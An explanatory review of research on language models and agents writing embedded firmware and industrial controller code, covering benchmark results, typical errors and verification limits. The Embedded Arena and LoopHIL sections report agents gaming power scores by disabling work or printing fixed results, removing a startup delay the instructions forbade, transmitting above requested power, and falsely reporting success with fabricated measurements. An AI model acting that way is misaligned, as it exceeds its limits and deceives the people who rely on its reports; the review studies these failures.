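The researchers also invented a temperature sensor, which no training data could have covered, and gave GPT-4 a table of the sensor's registers. The driver it wrote (the code that operates the sensor) was still largely correct, with occasional configuration errors. The table supplied most of what the model needed, and the remaining errors came from how it used the facts.

### EmbedBench

*EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao et al., 2026; first released June 2025) used Wokwi, a browser-based simulator, in place of real boards. Its benchmark, EmbedBench, has 126 problems with parts such as lights, buttons, number displays and small motors. Each problem has three to five tests, which check the state of the simulated parts. Earlier benchmarks often checked only what a program printed, which can be right even when the hardware does something else.

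The models had to write Arduino code for wiring that the researchers supplied, or design the wiring as well. They also had to move working Arduino programs to the ESP32 with ESP-IDF (Espressif's own framework for programming it in C) and to the Raspberry Pi Pico with MicroPython (a compact version of Python). For six of the ten models, the table gives the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

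| Model | Arduino, wiring supplied | Arduino, own wiring | Move to Pi Pico | Move to ESP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.6% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.4% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 29.4% |
| o3-mini | 47.6% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 39.7% | 50.0% | 52.4% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.3% | 25.4% | 46.8% | 2.4% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 11.1% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

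Newer models have replaced all of these, but the kinds of error are still instructive. On the ESP32, 211 of 504 programs contained syntax errors. The common causes were missing header files and calls to functions that did not exist in the ESP-IDF version specified in the prompt.

When the researchers passed the compiler's messages back to DeepSeek-R1 once, the number of its programs with syntax errors fell from 43 to 4, but the number of problems it solved rose only from 27 to 35. Most of the repaired programs therefore compiled but did the wrong thing.

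QwQ did better when it chose its own wiring, which isn't an option for someone whose board is already soldered. In one problem, it used 9,276 tokens to reason about a supplied circuit with pins A0, A1 and A2. With its own wiring, which started at pin 2, it used 1,565 tokens and got the program right.

### A display that shows 9 for 0

Some of the most common errors in EmbedBench involved the seven-segment display used on clocks and ovens, which draws each digit with seven bars. Bars a to f run clockwise from the top, and g is in the middle. A program stores each digit as eight bits, one for each bar and one for the decimal point.

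In one problem the bars shared a positive supply, an arrangement called common anode, in which a bar lights when its bit is 0. QwQ wrote this table for the digits 0 to 9:

`0x90, 0xF9, 0xA2, 0xB0, 0x99, 0x92, 0x82, 0xF8, 0x80, 0x90`

The first and last values are the same, as Xu and colleagues point out, so 0 and 9 look identical. Writing out the bits shows which one is wrong and reveals a second error, in the entry for 2.

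| Digit wanted | Value | Bits (point, g, f, e, d, c, b, a) | Bars lit | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0xF9 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 | b, c | 1 |
| 0 | 0x90 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | a, b, c, d, f, g | 9 |
| 0 | 0xC0 (correct) | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | a, b, c, d, e, f | 0 |
| 2 | 0xA2 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | a, c, d, e, g | No digit |
| 2 | 0xA4 (correct) | 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | a, b, d, e, g | 2 |

The value for 2 lights the lower right bar instead of the upper right one. The other eight entries are correct. The code still compiles, but a thermometer using this table would show 100 degrees as 199.

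A quick test could miss the mistake. In another EmbedBench problem, a counter starts at 0 and adds 3 at each press of a button, keeping only the last digit. The first three tests check for 3, 6 and 9, which QwQ's table draws correctly. The table would fail only on the fourth test, which checks for 0 after 20 presses.

Scarce documentation is an unlikely cause, since tables like this are common in public code. Xu and colleagues confirmed that StarCoder2's training data contains one, yet the model solved none of the 45 display problems and included a similar table in only 10 of its programs. DeepSeek-V3 included a table in 42 of its 45 programs but adapted it to common anode in only 7, and solved 3 problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 20, though over 40% of its reasoning went to working out the bits for each digit, which often led to mistakes. QwQ's two wrong entries could likewise be errors of memory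 or calculation.

### One press counted as several

When someone presses a mechanical button, its contacts bounce and the signal can switch on and off several times. Firmware has to treat these changes as one press, which programmers call debouncing. Poor debouncing caused 43 of the 108 errors in push-button problems when the researchers supplied the wiring, and 51 of 106 when the models designed it.

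Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that counts a press whenever the button is down and more than 150 milliseconds have passed since the last counted press. If someone holds the button for 400 milliseconds, the program counts three presses. The usual fix is to count only when the button changes from up to down. This is a reasoning error, since the code invents nothing. It is a nuisance on a counter, but it could make a machine that moves one step per press move too far.

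### Code that resembles the original

*RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models. Its 5,142 tasks concern the part of a device's software that runs above its hardware drivers, and most come from 15 popular open-source projects. In 1,426 tasks, a model had to write a missing function from a description. The model received either project context, such as nearby code and the functions it could call, or no context.

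| Model | With project context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.708 | 0.415 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.539 | 0.326 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.510 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.492 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.490 | 0.294 |
| StarCoder | 0.382 | 0.368 |

Five of the models lost between 39% and 52% of their score without context. A project's own function names are arbitrary, so a model that isn't given them has to guess, much as it does with an undocumented register.

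These numbers, however, are scores on CodeBLEU, the similarity measure from the car benchmark, and do not show whether a device works. CodeBLEU gives equal weight to four comparisons with the project's original code: short runs of tokens, the same runs with extra weight for keywords, the code's structure, and how data passes between variables. A correct function written in a different way would lose points. A model given nearby code can also copy the project's style, which could raise its score without making any more functions work. The last row of the table is also a reason for caution, because without context StarCoder, a small and much older model, scores higher than GPT-5.2.

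Huang and colleagues also tested state machines, a common design in which a device is always in one of several named states, such as idle, heating or fault, and events move it from one state to another. They found four kinds of error in the 50 incorrect answers they examined, and some answers had more than one kind.

| Error | Share of the 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Functions that don't match the project's API | 38% |
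| Condition checked at the wrong point | 32% |
| Branches merged or left out | 22% |
| Unnecessary extra states | 14% |

In an example of the first kind, the original code reads a variable called `wifi_enabled_`, but the model called a function, `is_wifi_enabled()`, that the project does not have. A compiler would catch this, but the second kind is harder to notice. One specification called for a factory reset if a device's first attempt to connect timed out. The model's version had all the right states and actions but in the wrong order, disconnecting before it checked whether this was the first attempt. The percentages cover only failures, so they don't show how often the models failed.

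### One task, six models

Some of the 610 translation tasks in RealEmbedBench involve moving code between real-time operating systems, which schedule a device's work so that urgent jobs run on time. Huang and colleagues ran the code for these tasks against tests, about three per task. They conclude that the hardest direction is from HarmonyOS, Huawei's system, to RT-Thread, another Chinese system, with an average pass rate of 0.1667.

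The paper lists only one task for that direction. Only GLM-4.7 of the six models passed it, which gives the pass rate of 0.1667. The opposite direction also has one task, which all six models passed. One task in each direction is too few to show that either is harder.

Among the remaining directions, FreeRTOS to HarmonyOS has the lowest average, about 0.45, and the researchers list 18 tasks for it. HarmonyOS may therefore be difficult for models after all, though mainly as a target. Even these rates are probably too high, because a note to the results says they count only code that could run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 0.788 for RT-Thread to FreeRTOS, which has 49 tasks, is consistent with this, since no whole number of passes out of 49 gives that figure, but 26 out of 33 does.

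In one translation error, code that waits for a message had to distinguish an empty queue from a timeout, but the translated version returned a general error for the timeout. The code looks reasonable, but a device that should try again after a timeout might instead behave as if something had broken. In another, the model replaced a lock and its signalling mechanism with a semaphore, which is a real function of the new system but does a different job.

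### Nine volts on the VIN pin

Electrical limits also vary from board to board. Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ElecSafety*, give the example of a 9-volt supply connected to the VIN pin, a power input found on many Arduino boards. The Arduino Due accepts 6 to 16 volts there, but the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010 accepts at most 5.5 volts, so following an answer that is correct for the Due could destroy the MKR WiFi 1010.

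In one test, six small open models had to classify a proposed action as safe, hazardous or impossible to judge from the information given. With only the board's name, the models averaged 40.8%, less than the 48% they would have scored by answering "hazardous" every time. Adding the manufacturer's limits raised the average to 51.5%. The best result in any condition was 69.5%, from Gemma-3-12B with the limits supplied. The models remained unreliable when a value was close to a limit or when the question left out something essential.

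The models often gave bad reasons for correct labels. Yang, Wang and Liu had Claude Opus 5 check 216 explanations, and it found that only 29 applied the manufacturer's limits properly. The most common fault was choosing the wrong limit. All six models tested date from 2024 or 2025 and have 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are little evidence of how today's leading models would perform. They do show that a weak model can fail even when it is given the right rule.

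### Scarce examples or harder code?

The best evidence on documentation scarcity comes from comparing frameworks, the ready-made code on which firmware runs. Arduino's framework hides most hardware details from the programmer and has a huge number of public examples. ESP-IDF and Zephyr, an open-source real-time operating system, are common in commercial products but require the programmer to configure more.

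In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write programs for 42 tasks on each framework and ran the programs on real boards. They then repeated the tests with short notes about the boards and parts. Human experts wrote one set of notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote another from memory. The table shows results from first attempts.

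| Framework | Did not compile | Compiled but failed | Worked | Worked with model's notes | Worked with experts' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino | 3 | 2 | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| ESP-IDF | 5 | 11 | 26 | 26 | 40 |
| Zephyr | 3 | 15 | 24 | 19 | 39 |

Zephyr programs compiled as often as Arduino ones but failed on the board far more often. Li and colleagues think this is probably because models saw less Zephyr material in training. Notes written by experts closed most of the gap, which supports this explanation and suggests that Claude lacked particular facts but could use them once it had them. Notes that another model wrote from memory didn't help with ESP-IDF and made the Zephyr results worse. But the experts had seen how Claude failed on these same tasks before they wrote their notes, so the notes might help less with a new task.

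One ESP-IDF task still failed in all five attempts, even with the experts' notes. The task used a 5-volt clock module connected to a 3.3-volt board, which made the board unstable in a way no program could fix.

In Li and colleagues' study each framework ran on a different chip, so a difficult chip could look like a difficult framework. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmbedGym*, a November 2026 study from the same university group, compared two frameworks on the same chip with the same tasks. A simulator ran each finished program and checked the state of the hardware. When the researchers repeated 60 of these checks on physical boards, 59 agreed. The results below are from trials in which the models could compile their code and correct it but not run it. (Agents that also run their code do better.)

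| Model | ESP32-S3, Arduino | ESP32-S3, ESP-IDF | nRF52840, Arduino | nRF52840, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 91% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 87% | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81% | 54% | 68% | 27% |

Across the eight models in the study, scores on the same chip averaged 9.2 points lower with ESP-IDF than with Arduino, and 12.3 points lower with Zephyr. The framework therefore affects scores even when the chip doesn't change. The gap is only two or three points for the strongest model, but the weakest models succeed less than half as often with Zephyr as with Arduino.

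Unlike Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to what the frameworks require of the programmer, such as setting registers explicitly and describing in a separate file how the parts connect. Both explanations fit the scores, because the frameworks with fewer public examples also require more of the programmer.

In EmbedBench, models did far better on the Pi Pico than on the ESP32, even though Xu and colleagues report that Wokwi hosts about 800,000 ESP32 projects and only 100,000 for the Pico. The number of projects for a board is evidently a poor predictor of how well models write code for it. One possible reason for the gap is that the Pico tasks use MicroPython, which is simpler than the ESP32 tasks' C with ESP-IDF and resembles the ordinary Python that models have seen so often. Many of the ESP32 projects may also use Arduino's framework instead of ESP-IDF.

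In Zhao and colleagues' compile-only trials, 4,772 of the 4,784 programs compiled, and 19.9% of those then failed. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the worst. The researchers examined 309 failed tasks that the models later solved when they could run their code. In a third of them, the program had a threshold or a pin's polarity backwards. If a pin with reversed polarity controls a heater's relay, the heater comes on when it should switch off. Another 27.2% involved errors in operating a part, such as wrong register addresses, bits or conversion formulas.

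### Parts without a public driver

All these benchmarks favour well-documented hardware. Zhao and colleagues based each simulated sensor on its datasheet and on public driver code already used on real hardware, so a part without such code was unlikely to be included. Huang and colleagues left out fields with little open-source software and chose projects by popularity. Both choices make a benchmark easier to build and check, but they exclude devices with little documentation, on which the same models would probably do worse.

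The tests also tend to supply facts that a user might need to ask for. Li and colleagues told the models which pin each part was on, as did Zhao and colleagues, so their scores do not measure how often a model names the wrong pin when someone asks where to connect a wire.

Current models can do well when the part is common and they have its datasheet. Yang and colleagues, who built DS2Agent, also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash write three complete programs for an STM32 board. One switched on a fan above a set temperature, one levelled a tilting platform, and one disconnected a load when the current rose too high. All three passed the researchers' checks, even when the model had only the converted datasheets and the board's standard development kit.

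Three programs and ten common parts cover very little of the hardware in use. *FlexEMU* (Lei, Ling and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 2,790 distinct peripherals (built-in circuits such as timers and serial ports) on microcontrollers with ARM Cortex processors alone. Peripherals that do the same job can have different names for nearly all their registers and bits. On STM32F4 chips, a timer keeps its period in a register called ARR and signals that time is up through the UIF bit of the SR register. On the FRDM-K64F board, the period is in MOD and the signal is the TOF bit of SC. A model with information about only the first timer can't work out the second timer's register and bit names from what a timer does.

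## Firmware agents that test their own work in simulation

An agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs and act on the results, so a firmware agent can test its program before anyone loads it onto a board. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works by having seven models write firmware for a simulated ESP32 that controls simulated equipment.

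Their tests are closed-loop. The firmware reads a sensor and switches a pump or heater, the equipment responds, and the response changes the next reading. An emulator called QEMU runs the compiled firmware on an ordinary computer, and a Python program simulates the equipment. The two exchange short lines of text, such as `SENSE LEVEL 25` and `ACT PUMP ON`. There are five tasks, in rising order of difficulty:

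- keep a tank's level within a range
- heat a chamber that responds slowly, switching the heater off early if the temperature is already rising
- hold the pressure in a vessel, but vent it whenever the door is open
- fill and heat a mixing tank, with the heater off while the level is low
- filter a tank until three readings in a row are clear, wait at least 400 milliseconds, then drain it, starting again if something disturbs the process

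### Two ways to get a pump wrong

The tank has one level sensor and one pump. The pump must start when the level is below 30, stop when it is above 80, and keep its current state in between. The pump must also stop if a message is unreadable or the last reading is more than 1,000 milliseconds old.

The table compares a correct program with two faulty ones. The first faulty program switches the pump on below 30 and off at every other level, so it never holds. The second has no timeout.

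| Event | Correct | No hold | No timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 25 | On | On | On |
| Level rises to 50 | On | **Off** | On |
| Level reaches 85 | Off | Off | Off |
| Level falls to 50 | Off | Off | Off |
| Level falls to 25 | On | On | On |
| No reading for over 1,000 ms | Off | Off | **On** |

Both faulty programs pass a test at levels 25 and 85. The program without a hold also passes a test at 50 if the level is falling, because the pump should be off then. In use, that program would switch the pump on and off around level 30 and never fill the tank. The program without a timeout would work until the sensor's cable failed with the pump running, and then the tank could overflow.

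An agent writes its program and its tests from the same reading of the instructions, so if it overlooks a rule in one, it is likely to overlook it in the other. García-Carrasco and colleagues call the resulting test passes "false greens". Their hidden tests for the tank check that the pump stays on in the middle range and that it stops after the timeout.

### Results from 420 runs

Each model attempted each task three times in each of four settings, for a total of 420 runs. In the main setting, the agent could build, run and test its firmware for up to an hour but saw no results from the hidden tests. In the blind setting, it had one attempt and no testing tools. In the other two settings, it could submit repeatedly. After each submission, one setting showed only whether the firmware had passed, and the other gave details of any failures.

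The table shows how many of 15 runs passed. The 95% confidence interval is the range of underlying pass rates that reasonably fit the result in the main setting.

| Model | Blind attempt | Own testing (main setting) | 95% interval, main setting | Pass/fail feedback | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 70.2–98.8% | 15 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 35.7–80.2% | 9 | 12 |
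| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 30.1–75.2% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 10.9–52.0% | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3.7–37.9% | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 3.7–37.9% | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0–20.4% | 0 | 0 |
| All models (of 105) | 37 | 39 | | 48 | 56 |

In the main setting, GPT-5.4's only failure was on the filter task, which no other model passed. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4-mini differ by one run, so their order could easily reverse in a repeat. The intervals also treat the 15 runs as independent, although they are three repetitions of five tasks. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, and the Qwen models ran in compressed form on a single graphics card with reasoning switched off.

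Testing their own work helped these agents little. Across all seven models, passes rose from 37 to 39, and GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with testing. There could still be a moderate benefit, because 15 runs per setting are only enough to reliably detect differences in pass rate of roughly 45 percentage points or more.

Nor did more testing mean better firmware. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B ran their own tests about 38 times per run and passed 2 of 15 runs each, while GPT-5.4 ran its tests 2.6 times on average. (The small models' scores may even be a little generous. The main setting supposedly allowed one submission, but the researchers recorded an average of 12.7 hidden evaluations per run for Qwen3.5-4B.)

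Feedback from the hidden tests helped more. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 4 runs with its own testing, 8 when it was told whether each submission had passed, and 10 when it was told what was wrong. Part of this gain may come from the extra submissions. The rest depends on tests written by people who already knew the correct behaviour, which someone working with an undocumented device usually doesn't have.

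### What the specification supplies

Nearly everything the agent needs is in its written instructions, including the thresholds, the time limits and the exact wording of the messages. A missed hold or timeout is therefore a failure to apply a known rule, not a hallucination. GPT-5.4 passed 13 times in blind attempts, which shows what a strong model can do when it has all the information it needs.

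The text messages also replace the electrical connections. On a real board, the firmware would read the level through an input pin and switch the pump through a relay or similar part. García-Carrasco and colleagues left this out to concentrate on control. As a result, no program in their benchmark can fail because of a wrong pin number, a wrong sensor register or a relay that draws more current than the chip can supply. Pin numbers, registers and current limits are the facts a model is most likely to lack for an unusual device.

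Repeated attempts do not supply such facts either. In the Zephyr tests by Li and colleagues, allowing Claude Sonnet 4.5 five attempts without feedback raised the number of tasks it solved from 24 to only 28 of 42. When it also had the experts' notes, it solved 41.

### Changing what the sensor sees

A simulator can supply missing facts if it contains them. The simulated sensors in *EmbedGym* follow their datasheets, so a program that writes to the wrong register gets wrong readings, as it would on a real board.

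Zhao and colleagues ran eight models on 598 tasks at three levels of access, for a total of 14,352 runs. Agents that could only compile their code passed 79.9% of the tasks. Agents that could also run the program and read its printed output passed only 80.8%, because they fixed 7.1% of the tasks but broke another 6.1%. When agents could also change the sensor's inputs, press buttons and inspect the parts, they passed 89.1%.

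In one task, printed output was not enough to reveal a bug. The firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and visible light, but the agent wrote the wrong control bit, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is also the normal reading indoors, so the output looked correct. The agent found and corrected the mistake once it could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and saw that the reading was still zero.

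Of the analog-input tasks that agents failed when they could only compile their code, they passed 29% when they could also read the output and 83% when they could change the inputs too. Being able to change the inputs helped much less on tasks that involved other devices on a network, raising the pass rate from 21% to 27%, because those devices already send replies that reveal errors.

Access to the simulator also narrowed the gap in pass rates between cheap and expensive models. With full access, GPT-6 Luna passed 89.0% of the tasks at about a quarter of a cent each, while Grok 4.6, limited to compiling its code, passed 89.5% at 7.5 cents each.

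Zhao and colleagues examined 501 runs that still failed with full access. In 96.8% of them, the agent had run the simulator with changed inputs. In 43.1%, the fault was visible in the simulator's output and the agent overlooked it. In another 34.9%, the agent tried only normal inputs and not the one that would have exposed the fault, as in testing the tank at 25 and 85 but not at 50 while the level was rising.

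Checking a program by the status messages it prints is a particularly weak test. AutoEmbed, an earlier system, has a model add code that prints these messages, then checks them. Depending on the chip, 24.9% to 37.6% of the programs that passed this check failed EmbedGym's hardware tests. Of the programs accepted only because they compiled, 29.0% to 38.7% failed.

### When the simulator repeats the mistake

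Suppose a model writes both the firmware for a heater and the simulator that tests it, and assumes in both that setting a pin high switches the heater's relay on. The relay on the real board, like many relay modules, switches on when the pin is low. When the firmware sets the pin low to turn the heater off, the simulator shows that the heater is off and every test passes, but the real heater is on.

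Zhao and colleagues took several precautions against this in building their simulated parts. A person chose the datasheets and approved a specification for each part. One agent then built the part. Another wrote tests without seeing the first agent's code and ran public driver libraries that already worked on real hardware. A model from a different family reviewed both agents' work. Other agents then attempted the tasks without seeing the hidden tests, which exposed faults in the tasks. In a trial of this process with 16 parts, 52 of the 58 corrections on the first board were to tests, some of which had accepted fixed or outdated readings as correct.

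Most of these precautions need a good datasheet, a proven driver or both. A poorly documented part may have neither, and in that case whoever builds the simulator has to guess the same facts as whoever writes the firmware. The agents in EmbedGym could also install public driver libraries, which would not exist for such a part.

A simulator that follows the datasheet can still behave differently from the physical part. Zhao and colleagues compared 60 programs in simulation and on boards, and the only disagreement involved a compass chip, the HMC5883L. According to its datasheet, the readings stay locked until a program has read all three axes. GPT-6 Luna's program read only two, so its heading froze in simulation. The program worked on the physical board because the compass there was a compatible clone without the lock. This mismatch was harmless, but a clone with an extra restriction could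 make a program that passed in simulation fail on the board.

All 30 programs that passed in simulation also worked on the boards. That is good evidence for these parts, though a sample of 30 can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 10%.

Some facts depend on the individual part. When Claude had experts' notes in Li and colleagues' study, the only Zephyr task it still failed used a rotary encoder, a knob that reports which way someone turns it. Manufacturers differ on which signal means clockwise. A simulator has to assume one convention, and if the real knob uses the other, a motor the knob controls will turn the wrong way.

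### Agents that control real boards

Testing on the actual device avoids a shared false belief, but a faulty program can affect real hardware. In *Embedded Arena* (Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues, 2026), agents had up to ten attempts to modify firmware, and an automated system loaded each version onto a board and measured it. The tasks included running small AI models within limits on current and temperature. The table shows the average share of successful attempts for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

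| Task | Score only | With documentation | With documentation and hardware measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak current at most 32 mA | 15.9% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Lower energy use | 25.0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| At most 37 °C, at room temperature | 13.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| At most 51 °C, on a warmed surface | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Measurements raised every average, but most attempts still failed in three of the four tasks. The benefit also varied by model. On the current-limit task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 90% of its attempts with documentation alone and 70% with documentation and measurements. There were only ten attempts in each condition, so the difference may be due to chance.

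The temperature limits are for safety, because devices like these may be worn on the body. Zhang and colleagues chose 51 °C as the point at which two minutes of skin contact can cause a burn. The original firmware reached 55 °C at room temperature, while GPT-5.4's best version stayed at about 32 °C.

Some of the failures were hallucinations. Agents mixed functions from STMicroelectronics' library into code for a chip made by Maxim, and called functions that did not exist. In other failures, agents tried to lower the measured power by skipping the work, for example by disabling the camera or printing fixed results.

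The Maxim chip's debugging connection, which engineers use to load new firmware, can become inaccessible if the chip enters deep sleep too soon after starting. The original firmware therefore waited two seconds before sleeping, and the instructions explicitly forbade removing this delay. Agents removed it anyway to save power, which locked the board until a person reset it by hand. Better documentation would not have prevented this, because the agents already had the information they needed.

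A limit that the agent can't edit gives stronger protection. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four radio tasks with real transmitters. In the simplest task, some agents with ordinary access to the equipment transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above the requested power, or roughly 80 times as much. When agents could reach the equipment only through software that refused commands outside set power and frequency limits, every run used the requested power.

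The same software supplied tested tools, expert notes and automatic checks that identified the faulty device. The agents completed 19 of 24 runs with it and 13 without it. On the hardest task, the number of models that succeeded rose from one of six to five. The agents had the hardware attached in both conditions, so access to a real device does not explain the difference. Each model attempted each task only once per condition.

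Independent checks also caught false reports of success. Without the software, the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, failed seven of their eight runs and reported success in all seven. In some of these runs, the model wrote the expected result into its output, and in others it generated the "measurement" in code. The four larger models failed four runs without falsely reporting success. With the software, the small models still made four unsupported claims. In another test, an agent saw that a chip's processor had stopped but blamed the wiring. This reasoning error could lead someone to rebuild a correctly wired circuit.

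The automatic checks can be too lenient. When Shah and colleagues also asked agents to reduce the device's power use on the hardest task, completions fell from five of six to one. The extra work used up time, and each change could shift the signal's timing. The commercial radio receiver tolerated much less timing error than the checks did, so a change could pass them and still stop the receiver from decoding anything.

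Espressif's *AI agent coding for ESP-IDF workshop* teaches engineers to keep these kinds of evidence apart. A successful build proves the code compiles, and the expected log messages prove the relevant code ran, but neither proves that an LED lit up or that a signal meets its electrical requirements. In the workshop's sample instructions, the agent must explain a diagnostic check before it edits anything, wait for a person to approve the diagnosis, and then ask that person to confirm what the LED does. The person can see whether the LED is lit, but needs a meter to check whether it draws more current than the pin can safely supply.

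## Programs for industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs industrial equipment such as pumps, conveyors and ovens. Many times a second, it reads its inputs, works through its program and sets its outputs, a cycle called a scan. Variables keep their values between scans, so a heater that has been switched on stays on until a line of the program switches it off.

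The 2013 edition of the IEC 61131-3 standard defines five programming languages. Ladder Diagram (which resembles a relay wiring diagram), Function Block Diagram and Sequential Function Chart are mainly graphical, while Structured Text and Instruction List are textual. The main experiments with language models use Structured Text, which looks much like Pascal, so they show little about how well models handle Ladder Diagram.

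Few controller programs are public because manufacturers guard their control logic as trade secrets (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025, *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*). Each vendor also has its own dialect, so a timer written for a Siemens controller won't compile for Mitsubishi Electric's iQ-R series. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a simple queue. The version for Beckhoff controllers uses pointers and methods, while the Siemens version relies on a proprietary data type and the instruction MOVE_BLK_VARIANT. Siemens adds hundreds of such functions to those in the common standard. An example for one vendor's controllers can therefore mislead a model writing code for another's.

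### Getting past the compiler

In an early experiment, *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 40 programs from a public library. It reports raising the success rate from 47% to 72%, but a program only had to compile to count as a success. The best result came from Code Llama 34B, after extra training on 596 library files and with compiler errors fed back one at a time.

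Yang, Wu and colleagues tested AI-generated code for 914 tasks in the vendors' programming software. Claude 3.5 alone produced code that compiled for 27% of the Siemens tasks and 58% of those for CODESYS, another widely used platform. With their system, which looks up vendor functions and similar programs and then corrects compiler errors, more than 90% compiled on both. The typical errors the team describes are Pascal-style control structures, mismatched data types and calls to functions the platform doesn't support.

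Kersting and colleagues had models write 100 programs for Mitsubishi controllers. The table shows the share that compiled in the vendor's software.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 73% |
| Small local model, extra training | 73% | 86% |
| Small local model, no extra training | 23% | 25% |

Retrieval supplied descriptions of Mitsubishi's functions and rules. GPT-4.1 with retrieval also had a much more detailed prompt, which may account for part of the gain. The local model matters because many plant operators won't send their code to a cloud service. After training on programs that had already passed the vendor's compiler, the local model nearly matched GPT-5.

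As with invented register names, a compiler rejects most functions borrowed from another vendor, but it accepts a real function that is wrong for the job. In Mitsubishi's dialect, ZPUSHP runs once when its condition turns on. If a model writes ZPUSH instead, the code is still valid, but the instruction runs in every scan for as long as the condition holds.

### Proving that a heater stays off

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, also used formal verification to check whether programs met their specifications. In this method, a tool called a model checker searches every state a program can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. According to Kersting and colleagues, the highest verification success rate in *Agents4PLC* was 68.8% across 23 tasks.

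Suppose a tank's heater must never be on while the level is below 20%. As a logical property, checked at the end of each scan, the interlock is

G ¬(Heater ∧ Level < 20)

where G means "always", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and". A model might plausibly write this program:

```
IF Start AND Level >= 20 THEN
    Heater := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF Stop OR Temp >= 60 THEN
    Heater := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The checker starts with the heater off and allows the inputs to take any value. In the first scan, the heater can come on only if the level is at least 20, so nothing breaks the rule. The checker then starts from the state "heater on", again allowing any input, and finds a violation. It prints the events that lead to the violation.

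| Scan | Start | Stop | Level | Temp | Heater afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | 50 | 20 | On |
| 2 | False | False | 10 | 20 | **On** |

In the second scan neither condition is true, so the heater keeps its old value while the tank empties. An engineer who tested the program by pressing Start when the tank was low would see the heater stay off and might conclude that the interlock worked. Adding `OR Level < 20` to the second condition fixes the fault. That line runs last, so every scan that reads a low level ends with the heater off, and the checker can prove this for all inputs. The mistake was a reasoning error, since the program contains nothing invented and the rule was in the instructions.

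### Proofs of the wrong thing

A program that never switches the heater on also satisfies the property. Ruling out that program requires a second property, for example that the heater comes on when someone presses Start and the tank is full and cold. The checker cannot detect that this second property is missing.

A property can also contain the same mistake as the program. Suppose the level sensor outputs a raw number from 0 to 27,648 instead of a percentage. A reading of 20 then means the tank is less than 0.1% full, but the proof still succeeds because the program and the property both compare the raw number with 20. If the model assumed percentages because it lacked the sensor's manual, formal checking would miss the hallucination. The proof also covers only the sensor's readings, so it would hold even if the sensor stuck at 50 while the tank drained. Even with a correct sensor and program,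 a 20% limit is unsafe if the tank's heating element is at the 30% level.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, ran AI-written programs on simulated equipment and found one that shared a mistake with the properties used to check it. The program, from the Agents4PLC system, satisfied every property the system had generated for it, then stalled. It would not release a workpiece until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could confirm only after the release. The properties contained the same misreading of the sensor. Here the machine only stopped, but a similar shared mistake could let a dangerous movement pass the checks.

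People write faulty properties too. For *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had PLC engineers audit a later, 117-task version of the Agents4PLC benchmark before reusing it. The engineers found defective checks in 43 tasks. The benchmark's faults included wrong constants, contradictions and properties true of any program. After the researchers revised 53 tasks, 607 properties remained, or about five per task.

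A program counts as verified if it satisfies at least 80% of its properties, so one with five properties can pass while violating one of them, possibly the heater interlock. A property also counts as unsatisfied if the checker reaches no verdict. In a separate sample of 1,293 programs, 32 used a standard timer, and the checker reached no verdict on any of their 174 properties. Delays and timeouts are common in plant control, so this method can reject sound programs and leaves engineers without a proof for some of the behaviour they most need to check.

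### Existing projects and simulated plants

Tu and colleagues, who work mainly for the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, tested seven models with and without a system they built, which gives a model a compiler, a running controller and notes on PLC programming. On the 117 tasks, the system raised the average share of programs that compiled from 85.5% to 99.2% and the share that counted as verified from 55.3% to 72.6%. GPT-5.5 did best, with its verified share rising from 71.8% to 82.1%.

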